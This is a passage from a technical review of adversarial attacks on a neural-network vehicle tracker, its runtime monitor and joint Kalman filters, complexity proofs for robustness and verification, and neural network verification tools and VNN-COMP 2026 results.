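| 5 | 20.01 | 138.59 | 30.51 | 0.06 | total only |
| 1 | 20.32 | 529.99 | 53.65 | 53.65 | both |

Of the 16 attacked tracks, eight break the limit on total deviation, and six of those never return to the original course. Among the eight, track 11 needs the smallest attack, so the solution to the robustness problem is its attack size, 6.81. The representative track is track 10, at 3.10. Huang and colleagues conclude that if the attack size is no more than 3.10, the total deviation is guaranteed to stay below 120. Their figures would support a higher limit on attack size, because no track falls between 3.10 and 6.81, and an attacker limited to any size below 6.81 can produce only track 10.

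The minimum cost is the same, 6.81, for any limit on total deviation from about 25 to 530. A lower limit makes track 10 a violation and reduces the minimum to 3.10, while a higher limit makes track 11 acceptable and raises the minimum to 11.65.

Attacks with a higher cost often do less harm. Track 3 has nearly twice the cost of track 11 and barely leaves the original course. The cost of track 9 is exactly the sum of the costs of tracks 10 and 11, which suggests that the attacker made both changes. The change in track 11 loses the vehicle when made alone, but the track recovers when the change in track 10 is added. Track 11's cost of 6.81 is also the difference in cost between tracks 2 and 3, and between two other tracks outside this selection, and in each of these pairs the track with the higher cost recovers too. If the difference always comes from hiding the same detection in the same frame,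 that change loses the vehicle only when made alone. Presumably the other changes alter the filter's speed estimate or its gate, so that it adopts a different detection next. A tester who had tried only the combined attacks would have concluded that this change was harmless.

The lost tracks went wrong in different ways. On track 11, the total deviation is about ten times the final one, so the gap must have opened early and then stayed near 50 pixels. That would happen if the tracker had switched to another car travelling in the same direction. On track 16, the deviation seems to have grown steadily to 937 pixels. Huang and colleagues say that in such cases the filter is completely misled and follows distant vehicles. In another example, a one-step attack with a cost of 6.49 made the tracker switch to a vehicle in the opposite lane, but it was back on course within four steps. One false reading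 wasn't enough to reverse the estimated direction of travel, so the next prediction still pointed forwards, while the oncoming car had driven out of the gate.

For resilience, the solution is 53.65, the largest deviation on tracks 1 and 11. The representative track is track 5, which strayed by 30.51 and recovered. Huang and colleagues suggest that a defender who keeps the maximum deviation at or below 30.51 can rely on the tracker to recover. That advice is hard to apply, because a defender has no unattacked track to compare with the current one. The published maximums also evidently cover the whole track, although the formula covers only the attacked steps. On five of the six lost tracks, the maximum equals the deviation at the final step, long after the attack ended. The value of 53.65 is therefore track 11's final deviation, not the deviation at which recovery became impossible. Track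 11 almost certainly passed through deviations below 30 on its way there, when it would have looked like a track about to recover.

A track can also satisfy only one of the two properties. Track 5 exceeds the limit on total deviation but still ends within 0.06 of the original. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in a different scene, where the deviation stayed below a limit at every step but was still growing when the track ended.

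### A monitor and extra filters

The listed failures led Huang and colleagues to make two changes to the tracker. The first is a runtime monitor, which watches the filter's uncertainty about the vehicle's position. This uncertainty normally shrinks as a track settles, then levels off. If the attacker hides every detection in the gate, the filter skips its update, so the uncertainty rises and the monitor raises an alarm.

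The monitor can't detect a false reading that the filter accepts, because the Kalman filter computes its covariance from F, Q, H and R, not from the measured value. An update with the wrong car's position reduces the uncertainty as much as an update with the right one. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor for sparse traffic, where hiding the target usually leaves the gate empty.

For dense traffic, the system adds joint Kalman filters, which follow both the target and the vehicles around it. In each frame, it calculates how likely each detection is under each filter's prediction. It then matches detections to filters, starting with the most likely pair and using each detection and each filter at most once. If a detection near the target is left unmatched, the system looks for an unmatched detection close to it in the previous frame. If it finds one, it starts a new filter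 and uses the distance between the two as the initial speed. It drops filters whose vehicles have moved far from the target.

When the attacker hides the target, the neighbouring cars' detections go to their own filters. The main filter has no detection to use, so it follows its prediction until the target reappears. This worked very well on straight roads but less well on bends, because the motion model predicts a straight path. In heavy traffic, the main filter may then use a wrong detection and end up further from the target.

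With both changes in place, no attacked track remained in the 17-track scene. The two complement each other. The joint filters prevent the tracker from switching to a neighbour, so hiding the target leads to a skipped update, which the monitor detects. Huang and colleagues report the minimum cost of a successful attack as infinite. (Anyone who reimplements their selection algorithm should start the minimum at infinity. The published pseudocode starts it at zero, and would report this case as a failure at no cost.)

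An infinite cost is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because a track counts as eliminated once the monitor has raised an alarm. The alarm warns an operator but doesn't correct the track. It may also sound often when there is no attack. Zhou and Maskell's detector misses about 11% of vehicles in ordinary footage. If those misses are spread evenly, a 20-step track with joint filters would trigger about two alarms without any attack. Huang and colleagues show one unattacked track with a smooth uncertainty curve, but they don't report a false alarm rate.

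Resilience did not improve from 53.65. Huang and colleagues explain that once the tracker switches to a wrong vehicle, it loses its information about the right one. A Kalman filter estimates the state of a single object under fixed assumptions and cannot recover from an error that large. They suggest giving the tracker extra information, such as what the vehicle looks like or where the roads run, so that it could detect the error.

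That explanation is reasonable, but the number doesn't follow from the paper's definition. The resilience problem is to find a minimum over the attacked tracks that fail to recover. If the new design eliminates all the attacked tracks, there is nothing to minimise over, and the resilience value should be infinite as well. The unchanged 53.65 seems to apply to a track that is already on the wrong vehicle. The new components make it harder to push a track off course unnoticed, but they would not bring back one that is already lost.

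### Whether the minimum cost is a guarantee

In the earlier revision, Huang and colleagues say that a minimum cost above the budget θ guarantees that "no attacker can succeed with less cost than θ". This would follow if the list of tracks were complete and each cost were the true minimum. The list is complete within the model, but the costs come from DeepFool and DeepConcolic, so each is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

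Huang and colleagues treat the costs as minimum perturbations because the best available attacks produced them. They acknowledge that attack algorithms differ in how accurately they measure cost, and say they chose popular and powerful ones for that reason. But DeepFool overestimated the distance in the one-neuron example by a factor of about three, and an error of that size would put track 11's true cost at about 2.3 instead of 6.81.

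The errors can also change which attack has the lowest cost. If the computed cost of track 11 is correct but that of track 17 is twice its true value, track 17 really has a cost of 5.91 and becomes the lowest-cost violation. With a budget of θ = 6, the algorithm would then wrongly classify the tracker as robust. The procedure as a whole is therefore not sound, because it computes the costs with a heuristic search, even though it enumerates the tracks exhaustively.

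A published violation has firmer support. If the attack algorithm has found an image change of size 6.81 that causes track 11, an attack of that size exists, and a smaller one would only be worse for the defender. The altered frames must still be run through the whole tracker, because the model calculates the change needed to hide each detection separately, and these changes can interact. The classifying network reads four frames at a time, so a change made to hide a vehicle at step 6 can still be in the network's input at step 7.

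Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) are more cautious about the field in general. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, which shares two authors with the tracker study, starts from the observation that "existing works cannot actually achieve provable guarantees" for such systems.

Certified lower bounds would repair the guarantee on the minimum size of an attack. For a given detection, a sound verifier can check whether any image change smaller than r makes the network miss the vehicle. If it proves that none does, hiding the vehicle takes a change of at least r. Adding these bounds along each track, in place of DeepFool's figures, gives a lower bound on the total change an attacker needs, as long as the changes don't overlap. Suppose a verifier proved that attacking track 11 takes a total change of at least 5.5, track 16 at least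 4.8, and each of the other six violating tracks at least 6. Then no attack below 4.8 would break the limit, an attack at 6.81 would, and the cases in between would be undecided. Track 16 sets the guarantee in this example although track 11 has the smallest known attack, so bounding track 11 alone isn't enough.

The verification problem would be fairly small because the classifying network's four image windows contain 1,764 pixels in total. If the windows don't overlap with earlier changes, each detection in each frame needs only one bound, no matter how many tracks hide it.

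Adding the minimum changes needed to hide two detections is unsafe if their windows overlap. The gate of a settled track has a radius of about 17 pixels, so two detections inside it can easily be close enough for this to happen, and one change to the shared pixels might help to hide both. The combined change would still have to be at least as large as the larger of the two minimums, but it could be smaller than their sum. A careful verifier would use the larger of the two bounds for such a pair, or analyse both windows together.

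Some conclusions don't depend on the perturbation sizes that DeepFool estimates. However large the perturbation, hiding detections at steps 6 to 8 of this scene can't produce a track outside the list of 17, so the final deviation can't exceed about 937 pixels. Similarly, if the improved tracker leaves no harmful track on the list, errors in DeepFool's estimates don't matter. A designer who changes the tracker so that every listed track is acceptable therefore gets a stronger result than one who shows that the unacceptable tracks require large perturbations.

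### What the list leaves out

The list covers only missed detections, because the attacker in this model can hide a vehicle from the detector but can't create a false detection or shift a real one. Shifting was the more effective attack in the driving clips of Jia and colleagues, but allowing it would make enumeration impossible. Hiding a detection leaves a short list of alternatives, whereas a shifted detection could lie anywhere in a continuous range of positions, each leading to a different track. The joint filters might not help either, since a detection that moves gradually away from the target could still be the best match for the target's own filter.

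Deviation is the distance from the unattacked track, which may itself be wrong. If the tracker lost the vehicle before the attack, an attacked track that stays close to the original still counts as robust. The dataset includes hand-marked positions for every vehicle, which could serve as the reference instead.

The full table covers one vehicle and one attack window. With the stated nine starting steps and four lengths, each track has 36 possible windows, and the video contains many vehicles. Huang and colleagues give individual examples from other scenes, but don't report what share of scenes have a violation under a small perturbation, or how the minimum perturbation varies between scenes. Their results show how this track fails, but can't be used to estimate how often the tracker would fail in use.

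The analysis can also run only after the aircraft has finished filming, because it needs detections from later frames to continue each track to its end. Huang and colleagues say their algorithm is effective for this tracker because they run it offline, and that large networked systems with hundreds or thousands of components would need a more streamlined method that works at runtime.

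## Why enumeration stops being feasible: proofs and counts

A computer can list 17 tracks almost instantly, but each additional attacked frame multiplies the number of tracks. A better algorithm might find the smallest harmful attack without listing every track, but complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that any algorithm can do so quickly in every case.

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if anyone can check a proposed "yes" in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. "Can an attack with a cost of at most θ push the track past the limit?" is in NP, because a tester can replay the proposed track. A proof of robustness needs the answer "no", for which no such check is known. NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for every question in NP. Nobody has found one,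 and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

### Robustness as a knapsack problem

Huang and colleagues argue that the robustness problem is NP-complete by translating a known hard problem, the 0-1 knapsack problem, into it. In their version, a buyer chooses from n items, each with a capacity and a price, and can't buy part of an item or more than one of each. The buyer wants the cheapest selection whose total capacity exceeds a demand W. Each item becomes one attacked step, with its capacity as the deviation at that step and its price as the attack cost, and W becomes the limit on total deviation. An algorithm that quickly found the lowest-cost harmful attack on any such model would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly.

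Suppose that three items have capacities of 50, 60 and 65 and prices of 2, 3 and 4, and that the demand is 120:

| Items selected | Total capacity | Total price | Exceeds 120? | Possible in the printed model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 50 | 2 | no | no |
| 2 | 60 | 3 | no | no |
| 3 | 65 | 4 | no | no |
| 1 and 2 | 110 | 5 | no | yes |
| 1 and 3 | 115 | 6 | no | no |
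| 2 and 3 | 125 | 7 | yes | no |
| all three | 175 | 9 | yes | yes |

The cheapest selection that meets the demand is items 2 and 3, which together cost 7. A buyer who always takes the best value first would start with item 1, which offers the most capacity for its price, and end up paying 9.

The last column shows a slip in the published translation. The model has a start state and two states for each item, "selected" and "skipped". As printed, arrows leave only the start state and the "selected" states, so a track that skips an item can't continue. However many items there are, the only complete tracks are the one that selects every item and the one that skips only the last. The unattacked track, which skips every item, is missing. In the example, the printed model would give a minimum cost of 9 instead of 7.

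The repair is to let both states of each item lead to both states of the next. If sᵢ¹ means that item i is selected and sᵢ⁰ that it is skipped, the arrows should be

sᵢ₋₁ᵃ → sᵢᵇ  for every a and b in {0, 1}

except that the first item has only the start state before it. This gives 2ⁿ complete tracks, one for each selection.

The penalties also need correcting. In the tracker model, an attacker incurs a penalty for hiding the detections nearer than the one the tracker adopts. The translation treats skipping an item as the nearer option but puts the penalty on the arrow to "selected", so selecting an item would incur no penalty under the tracker's rule. Moving the penalty to the arrow to "skipped" fixes this, because the attacker then incurs it when making the tracker select the item. With both repairs, the harmful track with the lowest total penalty corresponds exactly to the selection with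 the lowest total penalty, and the proof works.

The proof covers the general class of models, though, and the models it constructs are unlike a real tracker. In the knapsack model, the deviation at one step doesn't depend on earlier choices, whereas in a tracker a false reading at step 6 changes the prediction at step 7 and therefore which detections are within reach. If P ≠ NP, the proof rules out an algorithm that is fast on every model in this class, but it doesn't show whether the models that Kalman filters produce are equally hard.

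Knapsack problems are also easy when the numbers are small. A 20-item model has 41 states and about a million complete tracks. If all deviations are whole numbers and the limit is 120, a program can record the lowest cost of reaching each state with each total from 0 to 120, plus one entry for any higher total. That takes only about 5,000 entries, because many tracks pass through the same state. In the vehicle tracker, two attacked tracks will hardly ever have exactly the same estimate and covariance, so their branches rarely rejoin and this method saves little.

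### The claim about resilience

Huang and colleagues give no translation for resilience. They observe that the problem minimises a maximum, and cite a proof that min-max optimisation is NP-hard. That proof, in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020), concerns a different kind of problem, in which one player chooses a vector x to make a function f(x, y) small while the other chooses a vector y to make it large. A solution is a pair (x, y) where neither player gains by changing their own choice, and it may not exist. For example, there is no solution if f is (x − y)² and x and y are numbers between 0 and 1, because the first player always wants to match the second, who always wants to move away. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a solution exists is NP-hard.

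Resilience involves only one player, the attacker, who chooses a track. A program can then find the maximum deviation over the attacked steps by comparing a few numbers.

The argument also runs in the wrong direction. To prove a problem hard, one has to translate a hard problem into it. It isn't enough to show that the problem belongs to a broad family with hard members, because the family may have easy members too. Min-max optimisation does. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, point out that one of the hardness results of Daskalakis and colleagues relies on constraints that link x and y. It covers even some functions that become tractable once each player's choices are constrained separately. (Bernasconi and colleagues proved that a harder group of functions stays intractable.)

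If the states and arrows are listed in full, resilience is a bottleneck-path problem: find a route to a bad ending on which the worst point is as mild as possible. Let d(s) be the deviation in state s, and let b(s) be the smallest possible maximum deviation on any route to s. Then

b(s) = max(d(s), the smallest b(r) among the states r with an arrow to s)

For example, if a state has a deviation of 20, and the two states that lead to it have b values of 12 and 30, its own b value is 20. A program works through the attacked steps in order and looks at each arrow once. After the attack, every state has only one continuation, so the program can follow each one to the end of the track. It then picks the lowest b among the states that fail to recover. The computation takes polynomial time in the size of the graph.

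This method doesn't work for robustness, because one number per state isn't enough. A route that takes the attacker little effort but causes little deviation and one that takes more effort but causes more deviation may both matter later, so the program has to keep both. In the knapsack example, finding the selection that takes the least effort means comparing combinations, but the resilience answer is obvious. If a track counts as lost when its final deviation exceeds 1, the attacker has to select item 3 and should skip the rest, which gives a maximum of 65.

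Resilience on a fully listed graph therefore can't be NP-hard unless P = NP. A hardness proof would need a compact input instead, such as the detections in each frame, the filter's equations and the length of the attack, which can produce exponentially many states. It would also need a translation from a known hard problem into inputs of that form. Such a translation might exist, because the final estimate is roughly a weighted sum of the readings that the filter adopted, and deciding whether some choice of numbers has a sum in a narrow range resembles subset sum, another NP-complete problem. But the detections would have to be placed so that the gate accepts the right ones at every step, and Huang and colleagues don't attempt this.

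### How fast the tree of tracks grows

Huang and colleagues write that breadth-first search reduces the running time from O(2ⁿ), for a tree of depth n, to O(V), where V is the number of nodes in the tree. But V itself grows exponentially with the number of attacked steps. With two choices at each of 20 steps, the tree has about 2.1 million nodes. Recomputing every track from the start would take about 21 million filter steps, so storing the shared beginnings makes the search about ten times faster. Each further attacked step roughly doubles the size of the tree, so four more steps cancel that saving.

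The 17 tracks in the published scene came from three attacked steps, which works out at about 2.6 choices a step (the cube root of 17). The counts below are original estimates, not results from Huang and colleagues. They assume that the number of choices stays constant, and compare that rate with a quieter and a busier scene:

| Attacked steps | 2 choices a step | 2.6 choices a step | 5 choices a step |
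|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 17 | 125 |
| 4 | 16 | 44 | 625 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 12,600 | 9.8 million |
| 20 | 1 million | 160 million | 95 trillion |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 2 trillion | 9 × 10²⁰ |

The published experiments attacked at most four steps, so their trees were tiny. If one filter step takes a microsecond, which is plausible for a state of four numbers, then at 2.6 choices, building the tree would take about four minutes for 20 attacked steps, 38 days for 30, and 1,300 years for 40. Memory would run out sooner. Each node holds four numbers for the state and ten for the covariance, or 112 bytes, so breadth-first search would need about 29 gigabytes for 20 steps and 370 terabytes for 30. A depth-first search, which follows one track to its end before starting the next, would avoid that problem because it stores only the current track.

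For this scene, enumeration stops being practical at around 30 attacked frames, or 24 seconds of video. With five choices a step, there are two trillion tracks to list by the eighteenth frame. Assuming a constant rate may also be too optimistic, because the gate widens whenever the tracker skips an update. After four skipped updates, its area is 11 times larger and may contain many more vehicles.

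Attacking the neural network takes much longer than a filter step, but the number of attacks needn't grow with the number of tracks. As with certified bounds, one calculation per detection is enough, because the result applies to every track that hides that detection. If 50 detections are within reach in each of 20 frames, the 1,000 calculations would take 13 minutes at 0.8 seconds each, which is DeepFool's time on a much larger network. However, the published pseudocode runs this calculation inside its innermost loop, so a literal implementation would repeat it for every arrow in the tree. With 20 attacked steps, that would take more than six years.

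### Counting images and activation patterns

Enumeration was feasible in the tracker study because its model lists detections instead of images. Even a very small image has too many possible values to enumerate. An 8 by 16 image with 256 grey levels has 128 pixels, and therefore 256¹²⁸, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible values. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most one grey level, up or down, there are still 3¹²⁸, or about 10⁶¹, images to check. A computer that tested a billion images a second could check them all in about a week if only 31 pixels could change, but each further pixel would triple the time.

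A verifier can instead enumerate activation patterns, which record whether each ReLU neuron is on or off. The network is linear within each pattern, so a single linear program, an optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time, can settle all the inputs that share that pattern. Many neurons add no patterns because their bounds show that they stay on, or stay off, over the whole input region. With 100 undecided neurons, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. At a million patterns a second, checking them all would take about 13 days for 40 undecided neurons and 4 × 10¹⁶ years for 100.

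The figure of 2¹⁰⁰ is an upper bound, because some patterns may match no input. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) states that the number of linear regions grows no faster than n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer. With one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a flat boundary in the input space, and 100 such boundaries cut a five-dimensional space into at most about 79 million regions, which is few enough to list.

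This saving doesn't apply to images. An 8 by 16 image has 128 inputs, more than the number of undecided neurons in the example, so all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns can occur. Depth also removes much of the saving for networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Applying the same calculation layer by layer lowers the upper bound on their patterns from 2 × 10⁹⁰ to about 2 × 10³⁸, still far too many to list.

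### Why no verifier can be fast on every network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, using a translation from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three terms with "or", and each term is a variable or its negation. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can compute the negation of x as 1 − x, and one ReLU neuron is enough for a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

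y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The network computes 1 for each clause with at least one true term and 0 for any other clause. It then adds up the results, and the sum equals the number of clauses only when every clause is true. A verifier that could quickly determine whether any input produces that sum could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The difficulty is that a network's inputs can also be fractions. Katz and colleagues tried to keep each input within a small distance ε of 0 or 1 by requiring

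max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = ½ both terms are zero, so ½ passes the test. Take the two clauses "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x", which can't both be true. At x = ½ the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, both clauses get the value 1, and the network wrongly indicates that the formula has a solution.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identified problems of this kind and repaired the proof. One test that works requires max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) = ½. The left side is the distance from x to ½, so only 0 and 1 pass.

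Sälzer and Lange also repaired the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing a violating input and running the network on it, but they did not show that such an input always has a short enough description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the on-off pattern of the ReLU neurons and solve the remaining linear program. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. Without such a limit, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

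Froese and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. If it holds, the running time of any algorithm must have an exponent that grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so listing all the linear regions is essentially the best possible method for the hardest networks.

Running a network repeatedly, as a robot does, can make the problem even harder. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied a network that takes four numbers and returns four numbers, with each output becoming the next input. They asked whether any starting point in a given region ever leads to a given target region. With no limit on the number of steps, the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. With a limit, the difficulty depends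 on how the input writes that limit. If it uses tally marks, so that a million steps take a million symbols, the problem is NP-complete. If it uses binary digits, a short input can specify an enormous number of steps, and the problem is among the hardest in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. These results hold even for networks whose layers are only four neurons wide, so making a network narrower doesn't avoid the difficulty.

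### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-completeness means that, if P ≠ NP, every complete verifier is slow on some networks, but the networks people train may not be among them. Katz and colleagues checked whether the ACAS Xu networks met ten safety properties. Their tool, Reluplex, splits a problem into two cases, one with a neuron on and one with it off, only when it can't make progress otherwise. For one property, it produced proofs for 41 networks with about 1.5 million splits in total, or 37,000 per network. For another, it needed only about 570 per network. The splits were never nested more than 69 deep, although each network has 300 neurons. Reluplex ran out of time on four networks for the first property and on the only network tested for a third.

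The size of the input region can matter as much as the network. Katz and colleagues tested whether one ACAS Xu network gave the same advice throughout a box around a chosen input. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds when each value could change by up to 0.01, and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, when each could change by up to 0.1. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) profiles the difficulty of a case using two related measures, how close the network comes to a violation and how many neurons need a case split or a loose approximation. A larger box tends to bring the network closer to a violation and increase the number of these neurons.

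Some networks remain hard to verify even when their weights vary slightly at random. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, describes a result by Soltanalian on networks with a small amount of random noise added to every weight and bias. No sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time on every such network, unless all NP problems have fast randomised algorithms. Trained networks differ from these constructions, since training doesn't choose weights to encode a logic puzzle, and only experiments can show how hard they are to verify. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verification becomes difficult in practice for networks of more than a few million neurons, far more than the 40 or so undecided neurons at which listing patterns becomes impractical.

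## Proving bounds on the perception network alone

Complete verifiers can handle far more than 40 undecided neurons because one bound can settle many on-off patterns at once. They split the problem only where the bound is too loose. Verification is still NP-complete, but on some networks a tight bound keeps the number of splits small.

A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works. Let x be a change in brightness between −1 and 1, and let the position error in metres be

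y = max(0, x + 0.5) − max(0, x − 0.5)

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.05. In fact, y reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there as x increases.

### Exact and relaxed descriptions of a neuron

The first neuron's input, x + 0.5, lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and the second's, x − 0.5, lies between −1.5 and 0.5. Both ranges include zero, so both neurons are undecided. Bounding each neuron separately shows that the first outputs at most 1.5 and the second at least 0. This means y is at most 1.5, which isn't enough to prove the property.

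A mixed-integer encoding describes the network exactly. As Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, explain, it gives each undecided neuron a binary variable. Suppose a neuron has input a, between a negative number l and a positive number u, and output z. Let δ be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Four inequalities then describe the neuron:

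z ≥ 0,  z ≥ a,  z ≤ uδ,  z ≤ a − l(1 − δ)

The second and fourth inequalities force z to equal a when δ = 1, and the first and third force z to be 0 when δ = 0. A solver that maximises y under these constraints gets the exact answer, 1, but in the worst case it has to try every combination of the binary variables.

Linear relaxation lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear program, which is much easier to solve, but it also admits outputs that the real neuron can't produce. For a given input a, the output can now be as high as

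z = u(a − l)/(u − l)

This is a straight line from the point where a = l and z = 0 to the point where a = z = u. With the lower limits z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a, it encloses the neuron's bent graph in a triangle. For the first neuron, the line is 0.75(x + 1), which gives

y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − max(0, x − 0.5)

The right-hand side is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 1.125. This bound from the triangle relaxation is much tighter than 1.5, but not tight enough.

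Solving a linear program for every neuron of a large network is slow. Many fast verifiers therefore replace the triangle's two lower edges with a single line, z ≥ αa, where the slope α is between 0 and 1. Bounds of this form pass from layer to layer by matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors. In the example, the bound becomes

y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − α(x − 0.5)

With a slope of 0 or 1, its maximum is 1.5, no better than bounding each neuron separately. With a slope of 0.75, the x terms cancel and the bound is 1.125, as good as the full triangle. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search only makes the bound looser.

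### Splitting on undecided neurons

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap. The verifier splits the problem into a case where the first neuron is on and a case where it is off:

- If the neuron is on, its output is exactly x + 0.5. Then y ≤ x + 0.5 − max(0, x − 0.5), which is never more than 1.0.
- If the neuron is off, its output is 0, and y is at most 0.

Both bounds are below 1.05, so the proof is complete. The two neurons have four on-off patterns, but the verifier needed only two subproblems because it didn't have to treat the second neuron's on and off cases separately.

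The choice of neuron can matter. Suppose the verifier splits on the second neuron instead and keeps its earlier range for the first. The bound stays at 1.125 in both cases, so the verifier has to split again. If it recalculates the first neuron's range in each case, both bounds fall to 1.0, but recalculating ranges throughout a deep network after every split takes time.

A verifier can also split the input region. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, does this for small problems and splits on neurons in larger ReLU networks. Halving each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network gives 32 boxes, but halving each of the 3,072 input values of a small colour photograph would give 2³⁰⁷².

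The tool nnenum, from Stony Brook University, builds on an exact method instead. It represents a region as a star set, which consists of a centre c, a matrix V of directions, and linear limits on how far the region extends along them:

{ c + V w : C w ≤ d }

Multiplying by a layer's weights changes only c and V, so this step is exact. At an undecided neuron, nnenum can cut the star in two and add a constraint to each piece. In the example, nnenum cuts the region at x = −0.5 for the first neuron. The second neuron is undecided only on the right-hand piece, which nnenum cuts again at x = 0.5. This leaves three pieces, with outputs of 0, x + 0.5 and 1. No input produces the fourth pattern, with the first neuron off and the second on, so nnenum never reaches it.

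Path enumeration of this kind finds the exact set of outputs, but each undecided neuron can double the number of pieces. To limit this growth, nnenum also uses several levels of approximation while remaining complete.

### Results of the 2026 competition

The ACAS Xu checks that originally took up to several days are now routine. In VNN-COMP 2026, each of the 186 questions had a time limit of 116 seconds, and three tools settled all of them. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45. nnenum settled 183 without a graphics processor.

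The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The people who proposed each set of questions chose its time limits, usually so that the whole set would take no more than six hours. Most tools, including α,β-CROWN, ran on a machine with one graphics processor. Of all the questions, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 (59%), refuted 1,182 (35%) and left 208 undecided (6%), apart from its one wrong answer. Its results on eight of the 24 sets show how much the difficulty varied:

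| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photograph classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photograph classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
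| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor objects under camera movement (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 3.5 min | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Distance to a vehicle (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 min | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The overall figure of 6% undecided understates how hard perception networks are to verify, because nearly a third of the questions concern tiny sentence classifiers. Without those questions, the undecided share is 9%. All but one of the 208 undecided questions concern networks that process or generate images.

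The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 was by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property tested on it, partly because some of them let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Their test set also excluded most properties that an attack could refute or a basic bound could prove. These percentages therefore describe properties chosen for their difficulty, and can't be used to predict how often a verifier would succeed on a new network.

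One set contained 100 random 3-SAT formulas, each with up to 100 variables, encoded as ReLU networks. Four tools solved all 100, so verification can be manageable at that size even for networks that encode logic problems.

Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 questions with no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

### What the competition counts as a proof

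The organisers usually don't know the right answers, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool supplies a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. On the CIFAR-100 networks, ACT proved only 35, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. No tool found a counterexample for the transformers, so ACT received full marks. Its proofs may all be correct, but the organisers can't confirm this, and the team that proposed the set warns that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

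The totals also include answers that nobody intended as proofs. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and reports a property as safe if the extremes it finds are within the limit. Its description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", yet the count of proved instances includes 204 of them. nnenum's method is sound, but its program gave 58 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 54 of them on the sentence classifiers.

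Even the number of wrong answers depends on the scoring rules. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) scored the same answers in two ways. When a counterexample had to violate the property exactly on the organisers' computer, the tools had 62 wrong answers in total. When the organisers allowed a rounding error of one millionth, the total rose to 495, including 437 from SobolBox. α,β-CROWN came first under both rules, with 1,493 proofs, 1,082 refutations and no wrong answers.

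For 2026, the organisers decided that only an exact counterexample can overturn another tool's proof. A near miss, where the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, still earns points but doesn't count against other tools. The questions also change from year to year, so comparing the 2025 and 2026 totals doesn't measure progress.

### How many violations a quick attack finds

Several tools run an attack before they attempt a proof. Ladner and colleagues don't break the refutations down by method, but one entry, a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, allows an estimate. It first runs projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation and moves the input back into the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. If the attack fails, SuperSimple calculates bounds without splitting and then stops.

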